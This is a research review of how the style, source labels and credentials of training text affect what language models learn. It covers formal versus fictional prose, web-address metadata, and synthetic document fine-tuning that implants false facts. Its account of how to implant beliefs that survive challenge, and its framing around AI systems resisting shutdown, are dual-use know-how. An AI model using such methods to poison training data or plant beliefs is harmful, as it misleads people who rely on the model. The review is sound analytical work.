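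The social media and novel styles roughly tied, even though social media posts are usually about the real world and novels usually aren't. If the model had learned to discount fiction as such, the social media style should have done better, but it did slightly worse on universities and employers. The experiment seems to have detected a difference between formal and informal writing, as its title suggests, rather than between fact and fiction.

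Birth dates also raise the averages. Without them, the score for newspapers drops from 63.9% to 59.9% against novels and from 60.7% to 56.5% against social media. For employers, newspapers beat novels in only 55.0% of pairs.

Li and colleagues tested whether models favor newspapers only because the plain test sentences resemble newspaper prose more than they resemble a novel. They rewrote the test sentences in a more literary style, with people born "under the bright sky of" a city. The average preference for newspapers over novels rose only slightly, from 63.9% to 64.8%, and they conclude that the style of the test has no significant effect.

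That is true of the average, but the scores for individual kinds of fact changed a lot. The score for birth dates fell from 80.1% to 57.0%, and the score for subjects of study rose from 63.7% to 83.5%. The training was the same, so these changes come from the wording of the questions. The first set of scores therefore doesn't show that style matters most for dates. Five kinds of fact, each with one test sentence per wording, are a small sample of the ways to ask a model what it has learned.

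The preference persisted when each person had ten contradictory biographies, each in a different style. Models favored the versions written like textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia articles more often than those in less formal styles.

The researchers also measured learning speed on text without contradictions. They trained separate models on one style each and gave them multiple-choice questions after every pass through the data. Models trained on newspaper or scientific style learned faster and ended with higher accuracy. The researchers found the same advantage for correct spelling.

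Denser prose alone is unlikely to explain the difference in speed. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) describes invented events in news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts, as well as in structured lists of facts. Training on the lists, the densest format, improved the models' answers least. The lists were less varied than the documents, though, which may have made them less effective.

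### Other models, and what a score of 64% means

Li and colleagues repeated two of the contests with other models. For the two Chinese ones, they translated the templates into Chinese.

| Model | Newspaper vs social media (%) | Good vs poor spelling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 60.7 | 59.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 77.3 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| Baichuan-7B | 60.1 | 58.8 |

All four models preferred newspapers and correct spelling, but the strength of these preferences varied. Pythia had by far the strongest preference for newspapers and the weakest for correct spelling. If models judged all texts on one general scale of reliability, a model with a stronger preference for one would probably also have a stronger preference for the other. Li and colleagues suggest that the differences come from the models' pretraining data and training methods.

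Within the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size. The random tags had shown a similar trend.

It is tempting to read 63.9% as a measure of how much more a newspaper counts than a novel. The score only records how often one version comes out ahead. A pair with probabilities of 0.011 and 0.010 counts exactly as much as a pair with 0.9 and 0.001. Suppose the gap between the logarithms of the two probabilities varies from fact to fact along a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

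Pr(A, B) = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A score of 63.9% corresponds to μ/σ ≈ 0.36, so the newspaper's average advantage is about a third of the typical variation between facts. Pythia's 77.3% corresponds to about 0.75.

Much of that variation is unrelated to style. Even before fine-tuning, a model probably assigns more probability to Stanford than to a small college, which gives an advantage to whichever biography mentions Stanford. This noise pulls the score toward 50%, so a modest score could reflect a fairly large effect of style on learning. The score also can't be converted into a multiplier, such as "one newspaper-style text has as much effect as two novel-style texts." Finding one would require adding novel-style texts until their effect equaled that of the newspaper-style texts, but Li and colleagues always used five of each in these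 comparisons.

The formula also makes it harder to interpret why scores rise with model size. A model that learned nothing from either version would score 50%. Larger models tend to learn more from the same number of passes, so their higher scores may partly reflect better learning in general rather than a stronger bias toward newspapers.

### Agreement with other text as the cause

Li and colleagues explain the preference with their consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis. They propose that newspapers and scientific reports agree with most other training data more often than novels do, that the model learns during pretraining which features of a text go with such agreement, and that it later learns more from texts with those features. This is similar to implicit meta-learning, but with a whole style in place of a tag.

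They first tested whether they could create a preference where none existed. GPT-4 made up two sets of newspaper names, A and B, and each sourced biography began with "According to" and a name from one of the sets. For people in the evidence group, the training data contained one biography from an A newspaper, a contradictory one from a B newspaper, and several neutral biographies with no source, m agreeing with A and n with B. For people in the test group, it contained only the two contradictory biographies. The researchers computed the preference score for the test group, where only the newspaper's name could lead the model to favor one biography over the other.

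When the neutral biographies were evenly divided (m:n = 5:5), the score was close to 50%. When most of them agreed with A, the model also favored A for the test group on every kind of fact, and the score rose with the size of the majority. At a ratio of 9:1, the preference developed gradually and levelled off around the tenth pass through the data, twice the number of passes in the style contests.

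In a second version, all the biographies cited the same invented newspaper, Global News, and only the volume number differed. Volumes below 1,000 belonged to group A and volumes above 1,000 to group B. The model again came to favor the group with more support, which shows that the signal need not be a name. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that models can form preferences from complex relations such as numerical comparisons. But counting digits is an easier way to tell the groups apart, because a number below 1,000 has at most three digits and a number above it has at least four.

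The researchers also examined the model's internal representations of four of the invented newspapers, two from each set. The model represented newspapers from the same set similarly when their names had appeared at the start of the biographies, but it did not separate the sets when the names had appeared at the end. This fits the experiments with random tags, where a tag at the end of a definition had a weaker effect or none.

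### Reversing the preference for newspapers

One experiment applied the same method to real styles, replacing the invented papers with newspaper style and novel style. Each neutral biography agreed with either the newspaper version or the novel version. Without these biographies, LLaMA2-7B favored newspapers, as before. When they supported both versions equally, the preference disappeared, with a score near 50%. When nine out of ten agreed with the novel version, the model favored novels.

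The disappearance of the preference under balanced support helps to rule out some less interesting explanations of the original result. Templates in two styles differ in many ways besides how reliable they look. For instance, if the newspaper templates put the person's name before the facts more often, the reversal curse would give them an advantage. But that advantage should have remained under balanced support, since the styles had not changed. Too little learning does not explain the disappearance either, because the model did show a preference when the support favored novels.

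It is less clear what the model learned from the supporting texts. As with TechNews and BusinessNews, the model could have learned a rule for answering, roughly "plain statements agree with the novel version", and still have learned just as much from the newspaper biographies. This objection does not apply to the original preference, because the fine-tuning data in the original contests contained no neutral biographies.

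The experiment also can't establish where the original preference came from. Li and colleagues showed that changing how often a style agrees with other text is enough to remove or reverse a preference. This makes it plausible that such agreement created the preference, but the preference could have had a different cause. Confirming this would require pretraining models on data in which, say, novels agree with other text more often than newspapers do. Li and colleagues say that the cost kept them from running a causal experiment in pretraining. The main limitation they name is that all their data were synthetic, so the findings may not apply to real text.

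### Later work on conflicting text, registers and novels

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between newspaper style and novel style in 2025 or 2026, either on larger models or with real articles and books. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) reviews research on contradictions within a model's training data and finds only two notable studies, one of them by Li and colleagues.

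Pham and colleagues used the same method to generate biographies but wrote them all in one Wikipedia-like style, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the preference for formal text. The results do give a reason for caution about generalizing from invented people. The researchers trained one model on contradictory biographies and a second copy of the model on only one version of each. They then copied a single layer's activations from the second model into the first and counted how often the first model's answer flipped. With the best layer, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B flipped in 62% of cases for invented people but in only 43% for passages about real subjects. For OPT-2.7B, another open model, the figures were 67% and 30%. Contradictions about real subjects seem to be harder to localize within a model, and style may affect them differently too.

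The number of texts on each side may matter more than their style. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* kept style the same and varied how often each answer appeared. The researcher trained small models on math problems with correct solutions and with solutions that followed one consistent wrong rule. The models favored the wrong solution in 72% of pairs when the wrong rule had a 60:40 majority, and in 90% when it had an 80:20 majority. Even the 72% is higher than the score newspaper style produced for LLaMA2-7B. The models and tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that a moderate preference for one style could easily lose to greater numbers on the other side. Repetition has a similar effect in a prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse a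 model's preference.

Other researchers have trained models on real newspapers and novels, but they measured general ability rather than which claims a model believes. The results don't support a simple rule that formal text teaches more. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1.71 billion weights, each on up to 100 billion tokens of web text from a single register. On common benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the model trained on news was among the worst. The one trained on opinion writing, such as reviews and opinion blogs, came fourth, and adding opinion writing to a mixture of instructions and descriptions improved the results considerably.

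de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, got the opposite result for news. They took a Norwegian model with 7 billion weights and gave it the same amount of further training on different collections. Newspapers raised its average performance by 6.37% and nonfiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%. The two studies may disagree about news because Myntti and colleagues fed their model nothing else, whereas the Norwegian model already had a broad base of other text.

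Novels contain little that would help with exam questions, so the loss from fiction doesn't show that the model treated novels as less reliable. Fiction did help the Norwegian model write more varied text. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an older language model, trained with and without fiction. The version trained with fiction was better at keeping track of who is who in a text. A model can learn from a novel how a person continues and develops over many pages, but a template of a sentence or two is too short to show this.

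### Technical reports, forum posts and stories about AI

A technical report on AI systems that resist shutdown uses one of the styles that models learned more from, and a novel about a ship's computer does not. On this narrow point, the experiments directly support step 1 of the argument, since they show that a model can learn more from formal text even when both versions appear equally often. They also suggest that the advantage comes from the report's form, so a fictional laboratory memo in convincing technical prose might share it. An argument about AI risk in a casual forum comment reads more like social media, which did no better than the novel style, so much sincere writing about AI risk might gain no advantage over fiction from its register.

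The "novels" in the experiment are also unusual, because they state in flowery language where someone was born and which company employed her. A real novel leaves its general ideas about machines unstated, so a model would have to infer them before it could treat them as true or discount them. Li and colleagues tested how a model treats the same kind of assertion in two styles, so their results provide little evidence about how it treats a story.

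The preference score also applies only when texts disagree, for example if reports find that most current systems accept shutdown and novels suggest that machines never do. The report and the novel about shutdown both suggest that advanced AI systems resist being switched off, so a model can learn the claim from both. The learning-speed experiment is more relevant when texts agree. It favors formal styles too, but it doesn't measure how much a report would add for a model that has already trained on many stories with the same message.

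The model knew nothing about Olivia Hamilton's birthday before fine-tuning. A model trained on one more report about AI has already seen countless texts on the subject, and nobody has tested whether a preference of this size would still make a difference there. If the consistency hypothesis is right, a model gives more weight to a kind of text when texts of that kind agree with the rest of the data. If most text about AI describes obedient assistants, a model could therefore learn to discount the style in which people write about AI risk, even when their warnings are sincere, much as LLaMA2-7B learned from nine neutral biographies out of ten to favor novels over newspapers.

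## Web addresses attached to pretraining documents

Pretraining was too expensive for Li and colleagues, but other groups have run pretraining experiments with a simpler signal, the web address of each document. Web crawlers record these addresses, but developers normally discard them before training. The experiments test what changes when the address is kept at the start of the document. Most measure how much text a model needs to reach a given level of skill.

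### Knowledge in bits, and what junk text does to it

The idea draws heavily on an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024). In *Physics of Language Models*, they trained models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million made-up people, each with a gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer. They drew every detail at random from a list of known length, so they could calculate how much information a biography contains. A choice between two equally likely options is one bit, and a choice among 300 equally likely universities is log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. Each person's details total about 47.6 bits.

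To find out how much of this a model had stored, they used its loss:

capacity ratio = [N log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P.

N is the number of people and P the number of weights. N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), and S₀ is the number of possible combinations of details (about 2 × 10¹⁴). The model's average loss is p₁ on a person's name and p₂ on all of that person's details together. p₂ is 0 if the model has stored every detail, which counts as the full 47.6 bits per person, and ln S₀ if the model can only guess, which makes the second term zero.

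When each person's details appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, almost regardless of their size. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit per weight. The models could also use most of what they had stored, since after fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half.

Allen-Zhu and Li then added junk biographies to the training text. Only one-eighth of the text described the original people. The rest described people from a pool of 100 million, so large that each appeared at most 0.2 times on average. In some runs, the researchers put a special token before every biography of the original people. The table compares how much the models learned about the original people with how much they learned after 100 appearances without junk.

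| Appearances of each useful person | With junk | With junk and a token on the useful text |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/20 | 1/2 |
| 300 | 1/3 | No loss |
| 600 | 1/1.5 | Not reported |
| 1,000 | 1/1.3 | Not reported |

A model that saw these people 1,000 times amid junk text stored less about them than one that saw them 100 times without the junk. Adding the token made up for much of the loss. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to adding "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that a model can detect on its own which sites are rich in knowledge.

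This looks like implicit meta-learning from a source's record, but the record did not reflect accuracy. The same program wrote the useful and the junk biographies, and neither kind contradicted any other text. The useful biographies differed only in that their subjects came up often enough for the model to learn about them. This standard would class a site that repeats the same few conspiracy theories as useful and an accurate catalogue of product serial numbers as junk.

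Two variations fit this reading. When the junk repeatedly described only 1,000 people, it did no harm, presumably because a model can learn so few facts quickly and then has nothing more to store. The token also worked equally well when it was attached to the junk instead of the useful text, so it helped by letting the model tell the two kinds of text apart rather than by marking one as reliable.

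### Real addresses on real web pages

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried the same thing on ordinary web text. Metadata is information about a document, such as its source or date. For the first 90% of training, each document began with a line like "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The model could use this line to predict the document but was not trained to predict the line itself. For the last 10%, the documents had no addresses.

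The last stage was necessary. Without it, a model trained with an address on every document averaged 50.3% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning when the questions had no address. An ordinary model of the same size, 1.6 billion weights, averaged 55.7%. With the last stage, the average rose to 56.7%. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens of training text to reach that score, compared with 160 billion for the model trained with addresses.

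Gao and colleagues found gains at four model sizes, though the smallest model hardly improved. One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, is more relevant to reliability than the others. Each of its questions has a false answer that many people believe, so a model that had learned to give less weight to unreliable sites should do better on it.

| Model size (weights) | Ten-test average, ordinary (%) | Ten-test average, with addresses (%) | TruthfulQA, ordinary (%) | TruthfulQA, with addresses (%) |
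|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 51.5 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion (half as much text) | 57.8 | 58.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 |

The TruthfulQA score rose for models with 1.6 billion weights and fell at the other three sizes. The gain at 1.6 billion also appeared with two other collections of web text, so it may be real, but adding web addresses did not make models more truthful in general.

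The researchers trained each model only once. They repeated the last tenth of one ordinary run with different text, and the average varied by about 0.1 points. Two complete runs might differ by more, so gaps of two or three tenths of a point are weak evidence of a real difference.

### Prioritizing sources or grouping documents

Gao and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The model may learn which sources are useful and give their documents more weight, which is close to the consistency hypothesis. Or the addresses may simply show which documents belong together, which helps the model organize its training text better without learning which groups are good. Only the first explanation would support the claim that models learn more from reliable sources.

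They trained further models of 1.6 billion weights with other labels in place of the site's name:

| Label at the head of each document | Ten-test average (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Site name, such as en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full address of the page | 56.8 |
| A random string for each site | 56.7 |
| A topic in two or three words | 56.6 |
| Ending only, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Site name for the top 2% of sites, "unknown" for the rest | 56.3 |
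| Site name for the top 0.2% of sites, "unknown" for the rest | 56.4 |

The random strings worked as well as the real names, which shows that the model doesn't depend on the meaning of words in an address, such as "news" or "encyclopedia". Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that grouping is enough, but the result doesn't rule out the first explanation. The define tags were random strings too, and the model still learned which ones marked reliable text.

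The topic labels are better evidence for grouping. A label such as "technology leader biography" covers both a company's official page and a gossip site's account of the same person, so it gives little information about who published the text. Yet such labels helped about as much as site names. Some labels, such as "gaming forum", also describe the type of source, which weakens this evidence.

The results for rarer sites weakly support the same conclusion. A site outside the top 2% contributed no more than about 100 documents, which gives a model little chance to learn whether the site is reliable. If addresses worked only through reputation, hiding the names of these sites should have barely lowered performance. It lowered performance by 0.4 points, though that is a small difference to draw from single runs.

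The model learned what text from particular sites is like. When Gao and colleagues put the address of 4chan before a set of common-sense questions, the model answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 60.9% with the address of a children's trivia site and 54.7% with no address. But these addresses were in the prompt, so the model may have learned just as much from 4chan's pages and produced lower-scoring answers because it was imitating the site.

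### Addresses against quality scores

If models benefit from information about which documents are good, developers could label the documents by quality. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared web addresses with other labels, including one for quality. Each model had 1.5 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages already filtered for educational value. One model received each page's full address, another received a quality score, and a third received a label combining one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, such as "health" and "knowledge article". In each case, a random tenth of the training text had no label. This replaced the separate final stage of training.

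Only the addresses sped up learning. After 60 billion tokens, the model trained with them had the same average score on nine tests as an ordinary model trained on all 100 billion. The quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. Addresses are longer than the other labels, so the researchers added the other labels to the address to check whether length alone explained the benefit. The model did worse, and with both an address and a quality score, its final average was 46.1%, below the ordinary model's 46.7%.

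Web addresses helped mainly when the prompt included worked examples. With five examples before each question, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8%, 1.1 points more than the model trained without them. With no examples, its lead was only 0.2 points. Fan and colleagues connect this with earlier work suggesting that a model needs a longer prompt to infer what kind of text it has been given. If addresses had led the model to store more facts, or to give more weight to the true ones, it should probably have had a clear lead without examples too. Gao and colleagues also used five examples in their main tests.

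In their May 2025 study, Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the benefit of Gao's two-stage procedure. A model trained with site names for the first 90% of training and without them for the last 10% did no better than an ordinary one. They mention differences in data, models and testing software as possible reasons. Two groups have now found that addresses can help, but the size of the benefit and the conditions for it are unsettled.

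In November 2025, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues revised the conclusion about quality scores in *Beyond URLs*, which shares two authors with the earlier paper. They noticed that the original scores gave the model little information. The scale ran from 0 to 5, but FineWeb-Edu leaves out pages that score below 3, so every page had a 3, 4 or 5. The researchers replaced these whole numbers with two-digit scores from 25 to 50. They also had a language model write a free-form topic and format for each document instead of choosing them from the fixed list.

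| Label at the head of each document | Number of possible labels | Nine-test average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 46.7 |
| Full address | One per page | 47.7 |
| Coarse quality score | 3 | 46.6 |
| Fine quality score | 26 | 47.3 |
| Coarse topic and format | 576 | 46.7 |
| Fine topic and format | Unlimited | 47.3 |
| The same five blank tokens every time | 1 | 47.1 |

With fine-grained quality scores, the model matched the ordinary model's 100-billion-token result after 60 billion tokens, the same as with addresses. With fine-grained topic labels, it needed 80 billion. Figures higher than the ordinary model's are averages of three runs.

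The researchers conclude that a label has to be fine-grained to help. This holds within each pair, but the number of possible labels can't be the whole explanation, because 26 quality scores helped and 576 combinations of topic and format did not. Even the blank tokens, which were identical for every document, helped somewhat. The model had learned to use them differently with documents of different quality, so part of the benefit may come from giving the model somewhere to store information it has inferred about a text.

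### Why a label meaning "good" did less than an address

The web address sped up learning but the coarse quality score did not, even though the score was the closest thing in these experiments to a direct label of text quality. If addresses helped mainly by showing the model which documents deserve more weight, the score should have helped too, and more directly, since the model would not have to infer each site's quality. The address must therefore give the model something more than a rough indication of quality.

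Fan and colleagues tested parts of the address separately. The average was 47.2% with only the site's name and 46.9% with only the part after it. The whole address did better than either. The part after the site's name often briefly summarizes the page, as in "wiki/Metadata", and has nothing to do with the publisher's reputation. The opening "https://" brought no benefit.

A result with labels at the end of documents also suggests that reputation is not the main cause. The coarse quality score had been useless at the start of documents, but it raised the average to 47.1% when the model had to predict it after processing the text. A label at the end can't make the model discount the text before it. The gain more likely comes from practice in recognizing quality, which would help the model organize what it learns.

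The coarse score's failure supports only limited conclusions. FineWeb-Edu already excluded the worst pages, so the score separated good pages from very good ones. A label that separated encyclopedias from spam might help much more. The score also measures how educational a page is, and a clear, well-organized page can still be wrong. Finer scores did help, which shows that information about quality can be useful.

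Addresses themselves may convey some of that information. Fan and colleagues trained probes to predict a document's quality score, and the probes did better with the model trained with addresses than with the ordinary one. The model therefore seems to have learned differences in quality from the addresses. This doesn't show whether it learned less from the poorer pages, and the researchers say they still lack a clear understanding of why metadata works.

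*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes pretraining with the content type (such as book, paper or web page), language, domain and source placed at the start of each text.

### When two sources disagree

None of these experiments gave a model contradictory claims from a prestigious source and a dubious one, then tested which claim its answers matched. Better test scores can't replace such a test, because a model may score higher by learning more from every source, including the dubious ones.

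Addresses could even make it easier for a model to leave a contradiction unresolved. Suppose an encyclopedia dates the opening of a bridge to 1931 and a message board dates it to 1947. Without addresses, a model can't predict both texts well. With them, it can learn to predict 1931 after one address and 1947 after the other, and its loss will be low on both. When someone later asks about the bridge and gives no address, an ideal predictor would answer as follows:

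P(1931 | question) = Σₛ P(s | question) × P(1931 | question, s).

The sum runs over the possible sources s. The first factor is the probability that a text like this one comes from source s, and the second is the probability that this source would give 1931. Neither measures how often the source is right. If two-thirds of the texts that resemble the question come from the message board, the predictor will assign 1947 the higher probability. A real model has limited capacity and uses the same weights for all its sources, so it could still show a reputation effect like the one with the random tags. But the advantage of having addresses doesn't depend on that effect.

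Li, Cai and Shen (2026), in *KoCo*, came closest to measuring such an effect. They trained Gao's 1.6-billion-parameter model on another 8 billion tokens, with labels for the type of source, the type of content and how long the information was likely to stay valid. Afterwards, its TruthfulQA score depended on the label in the prompt. It scored about 35% with labels for 4chan, Reddit and X, and 40.4% with a label for an official FAQ. Without any label it scored 36.6%, compared with 36.3% before the extra training and 35.2% for a copy trained on the same text without labels. The model had learned to associate official pages with fewer misconceptions than message boards, but this barely improved its answers when the prompt named no source.

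Another experiment did use questions with competing answers, although both answers were correct. For example, the answer to "Which agency releases census numbers?" depends on the country. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) pretrained models on news articles, with or without the web address, country and continent at the head of each article. They then asked each of 1,700 such questions twice, naming a different place in the prompt each time, and counted how often the model preferred the right answer both times. At 3 billion weights, the model trained with labels did this in 24.1% of cases and the model trained without them in 21.4%. At 1 billion weights, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%.

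The labels thus helped the larger model distinguish between several answers, though it still failed on three-quarters of the pairs. The model didn't have to favor one source over another. An experiment on belief would need to present incompatible claims equally often during pretraining, one under a trusted address and the other under a distrusted one, and then ask questions with no address.

Web addresses might help a model learn more quickly what a research institute says about AI systems that resist shutdown, but they might equally help it learn how machines behave in stories. In the web text that Gao and colleagues used, fanfiction.net, a site for amateur fiction, was the fifth most common source. KoCo's content labels separate fictional from non-fictional narrative, but removing the content label changed the model's average score by only 0.02 points. The TruthfulQA test compared message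 boards with official pages rather than stories with reports.

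## False facts taught with and without credentials and disclaimers

The experiments with web addresses mostly measured skill rather than what a model believes. Synthetic document fine-tuning is better suited to studying belief because the experimenter can vary how authoritative the documents look while keeping the claim the same. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) did this with 24 false facts. Attributing a claim to famous experts did not make the model believe it more, which is the strongest evidence so far against a large effect of authority. The model still came to believe most of the claims when every document opened with a warning that its content was false.

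### How the researchers implant a fact

The process starts with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact is true. One context claims that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. It credits the discovery to an invented Dr. Elena Marconi and cites a study of 14 million trades by the Oxford Financial Mathematics Institute, which is also invented.

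A language model then lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. It proposes specific documents of each type, writes them in full, and then criticizes and revises them. This yields about 40,000 documents per fact. At roughly 500 tokens each, they total 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate.

Slocum and colleagues mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and used the mixture to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model that had already been through post-training. They did this with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also started every synthetic document with the same short tag. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. In most experiments, each model learned a single false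 fact.

| Kind of fact | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the end of the model's training data | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Event after the end of the model's training data | 5 | The Assad regime crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

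The egregious facts contradict basic knowledge that appears many times in the model's training data, while the false events are set after that data ends, so they don't conflict with anything the model has learned.

### Testing how deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth. One part is generality, which is how much the model uses the fact in tasks that do not mention it. For the false claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety protocols for a bakery kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out.

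Robustness is how well the belief survives a challenge. The researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

Finally, the researchers tested whether the model represents the implanted claim internally as it represents true statements. They trained linear probes on ordinary true and false statements, then checked whether the probes classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false.

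The implanted beliefs held up in these tests, except for many of the egregious facts. In debates, the models often pushed back and cited supporting details from the universe context. Longer reasoning made almost no difference: Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, rarely changed its position while thinking for up to 1,200 tokens. A model that only had the false fact in its prompt also used it in related tasks, but often abandoned it under pressure.

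The beliefs could still be inconsistent. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A stricter set of probes, trained specifically to tell implanted falsehoods from truths, also detected most of the false facts in a smaller Llama model. They missed every false event set after the training cutoff and three of the five set before it.

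Slocum and colleagues used three more direct measures for many comparisons between sets of documents: open-ended questions about the fact, multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, and context comparison. In context comparison, the model reads the true and false accounts in full and judges which is more likely.

### Famous experts, invented experts and no experts

The researchers designed one test in response to the work on implicit meta-learning. They had Claude, Anthropic's model, revise the finished documents in four ways, with as few other changes as possible:

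- It replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones.
- It replaced them with believable invented ones.
- It removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility, real or invented.
- It replaced technical language with layman's terms.

Changing the people and institutions made no difference. The model believed a claim from a famous institution no more firmly than the same claim attributed to no one.

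Stating the false facts in layman's terms lowered models' belief in them on some measures, especially context comparison. This fits the preference for newspaper style over novel style, but the researchers caution against concluding much from it. Rewriting the language changed much more of each text than swapping names did, and it often produced generic-looking documents, so they could not tell what had lowered the scores. The design of context comparison may also have lowered them, because its two accounts are highly technical and a model that had learned the fact in everyday words had to recognize it in unfamiliar ones.

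After training on the Fibonacci documents, the model recommended that a university teach finance students psychology, and it cited Dr. Marconi's research and the Oxford institute's study as evidence. It had apparently learned the credentials as part of the same story as the claim they support. That may be one reason they add so little, since an invented expert can make a claim more believable only if the model already has a reason to believe in the expert.

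### Document features that changed belief

Other changes to the documents had much larger effects. In one test, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that contradicted the universe context in places, supported the fact only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as the placeholder "[Name Here]". Claude then revised them with different goals. Making the documents consistent with the universe context strengthened belief substantially, as did stating its content more clearly and directly. Making the documents more realistic had a much smaller effect.

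Models applied a false fact more widely when the documents teaching it were more diverse. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. At the low end, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but they were much less likely to apply the fact elsewhere.

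Belief usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Egregious claims needed more, and new documents worked better for them than repeated ones. One such claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to mark code that reviewers skip. When the researchers trained for the same number of steps on only 2,000 different documents, belief in this claim on open-ended questions fell from 80% to 50%.

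A fact's prior plausibility also mattered a lot. Before fine-tuning, the researchers recorded how much probability the original model gave to the false options in the multiple-choice questions. On most measures, that probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in belief between the 24 facts. The model's own ratings of how plausible each fact sounded predicted belief less well.

Since models learn more from direct statements, the technical report on shutdown may teach its claim better than the novel about the ship's computer, regardless of the report's authority. The claim's plausibility helps both texts equally. Models have already been trained on the idea many times, so it is probably closer to the subtle facts than to the inverse cube law, and the model learned the subtle facts without an eminent source.

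### How the test could have missed an effect

All the synthetic documents about a fact agreed with one another, so the model never saw a professor and an anonymous post disagree. For most of the facts, the only conflicting information came from pretraining. When sources conflict directly, as TechNews and BusinessNews did, even a slight preference for one source can determine the model's answer.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on texts about 52 well-established facts, varying the share of texts that were false. The false texts gave a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when a tenth of the texts were false, 27–33% when half were, and more than 55% when at least nine-tenths were. The true and false versions came in the same five styles,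 from social media to academic prose, so style did not indicate which were true. An authority effect would be easiest to detect when true and false texts are evenly balanced, but Slocum's documents were entirely one-sided.

High belief rates can also hide a difference. Suppose that credentials multiply the odds of a false answer by r. A belief rate of p then becomes

new rate = rp / (1 − p + rp).

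Belief on open-ended questions was already close to its maximum for many facts, which would make an effect of credentials hard to detect. If credentials double the odds of belief, a rate of 50% rises to 67%, but a rate of 95% rises only to 97%. The same test with 2,000 documents, when belief is only beginning to form, would have been more sensitive. But high initial belief can't explain the whole result, because credentials also made no difference to scores on context comparison, which had more room to rise and did change with the version in layman's terms.

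The fine-tuning was short compared with pretraining, but it devoted a very large amount of text to a single claim. If a model learns slightly more from each credible document, the difference could matter for an obscure claim that appears ten times in pretraining, yet be invisible after 40,000 documents. Synthetic document fine-tuning also has side effects that ordinary training on broad text may not share. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports that it leaves easily readable traces in a model's internal representations and damages some of its capabilities.

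The comparison was also mild, because no version gave the model a reason to distrust the documents. The invented institutions sounded respectable, and no document came from a gossip site or a notorious hoaxer. The experiment with random tags found a clear gap between good and bad records, but no consistent advantage of a good record over none. Given that finding, a null result is not surprising in Slocum's test, which compared well-known names with unknown ones.

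Authority could therefore still matter when evidence is sparse or conflicting, or when a source has a bad reputation. But given the test results, it is hard to argue that a model learns much more from a text by a distinguished author or institution when nothing contradicts the text.

### Documents labeled as false

Slocum and colleagues placed a disclaimer at the top of every document, giving the model an explicit reason to distrust it. The short version stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The long version also summarized the false account and pointed out which parts were untrue.

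Both reduced belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. A more conspicuous label, marking the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better. Disclaimers in synthetic user-assistant conversations also reduced belief only in the egregious facts. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly whether the labeled documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false.

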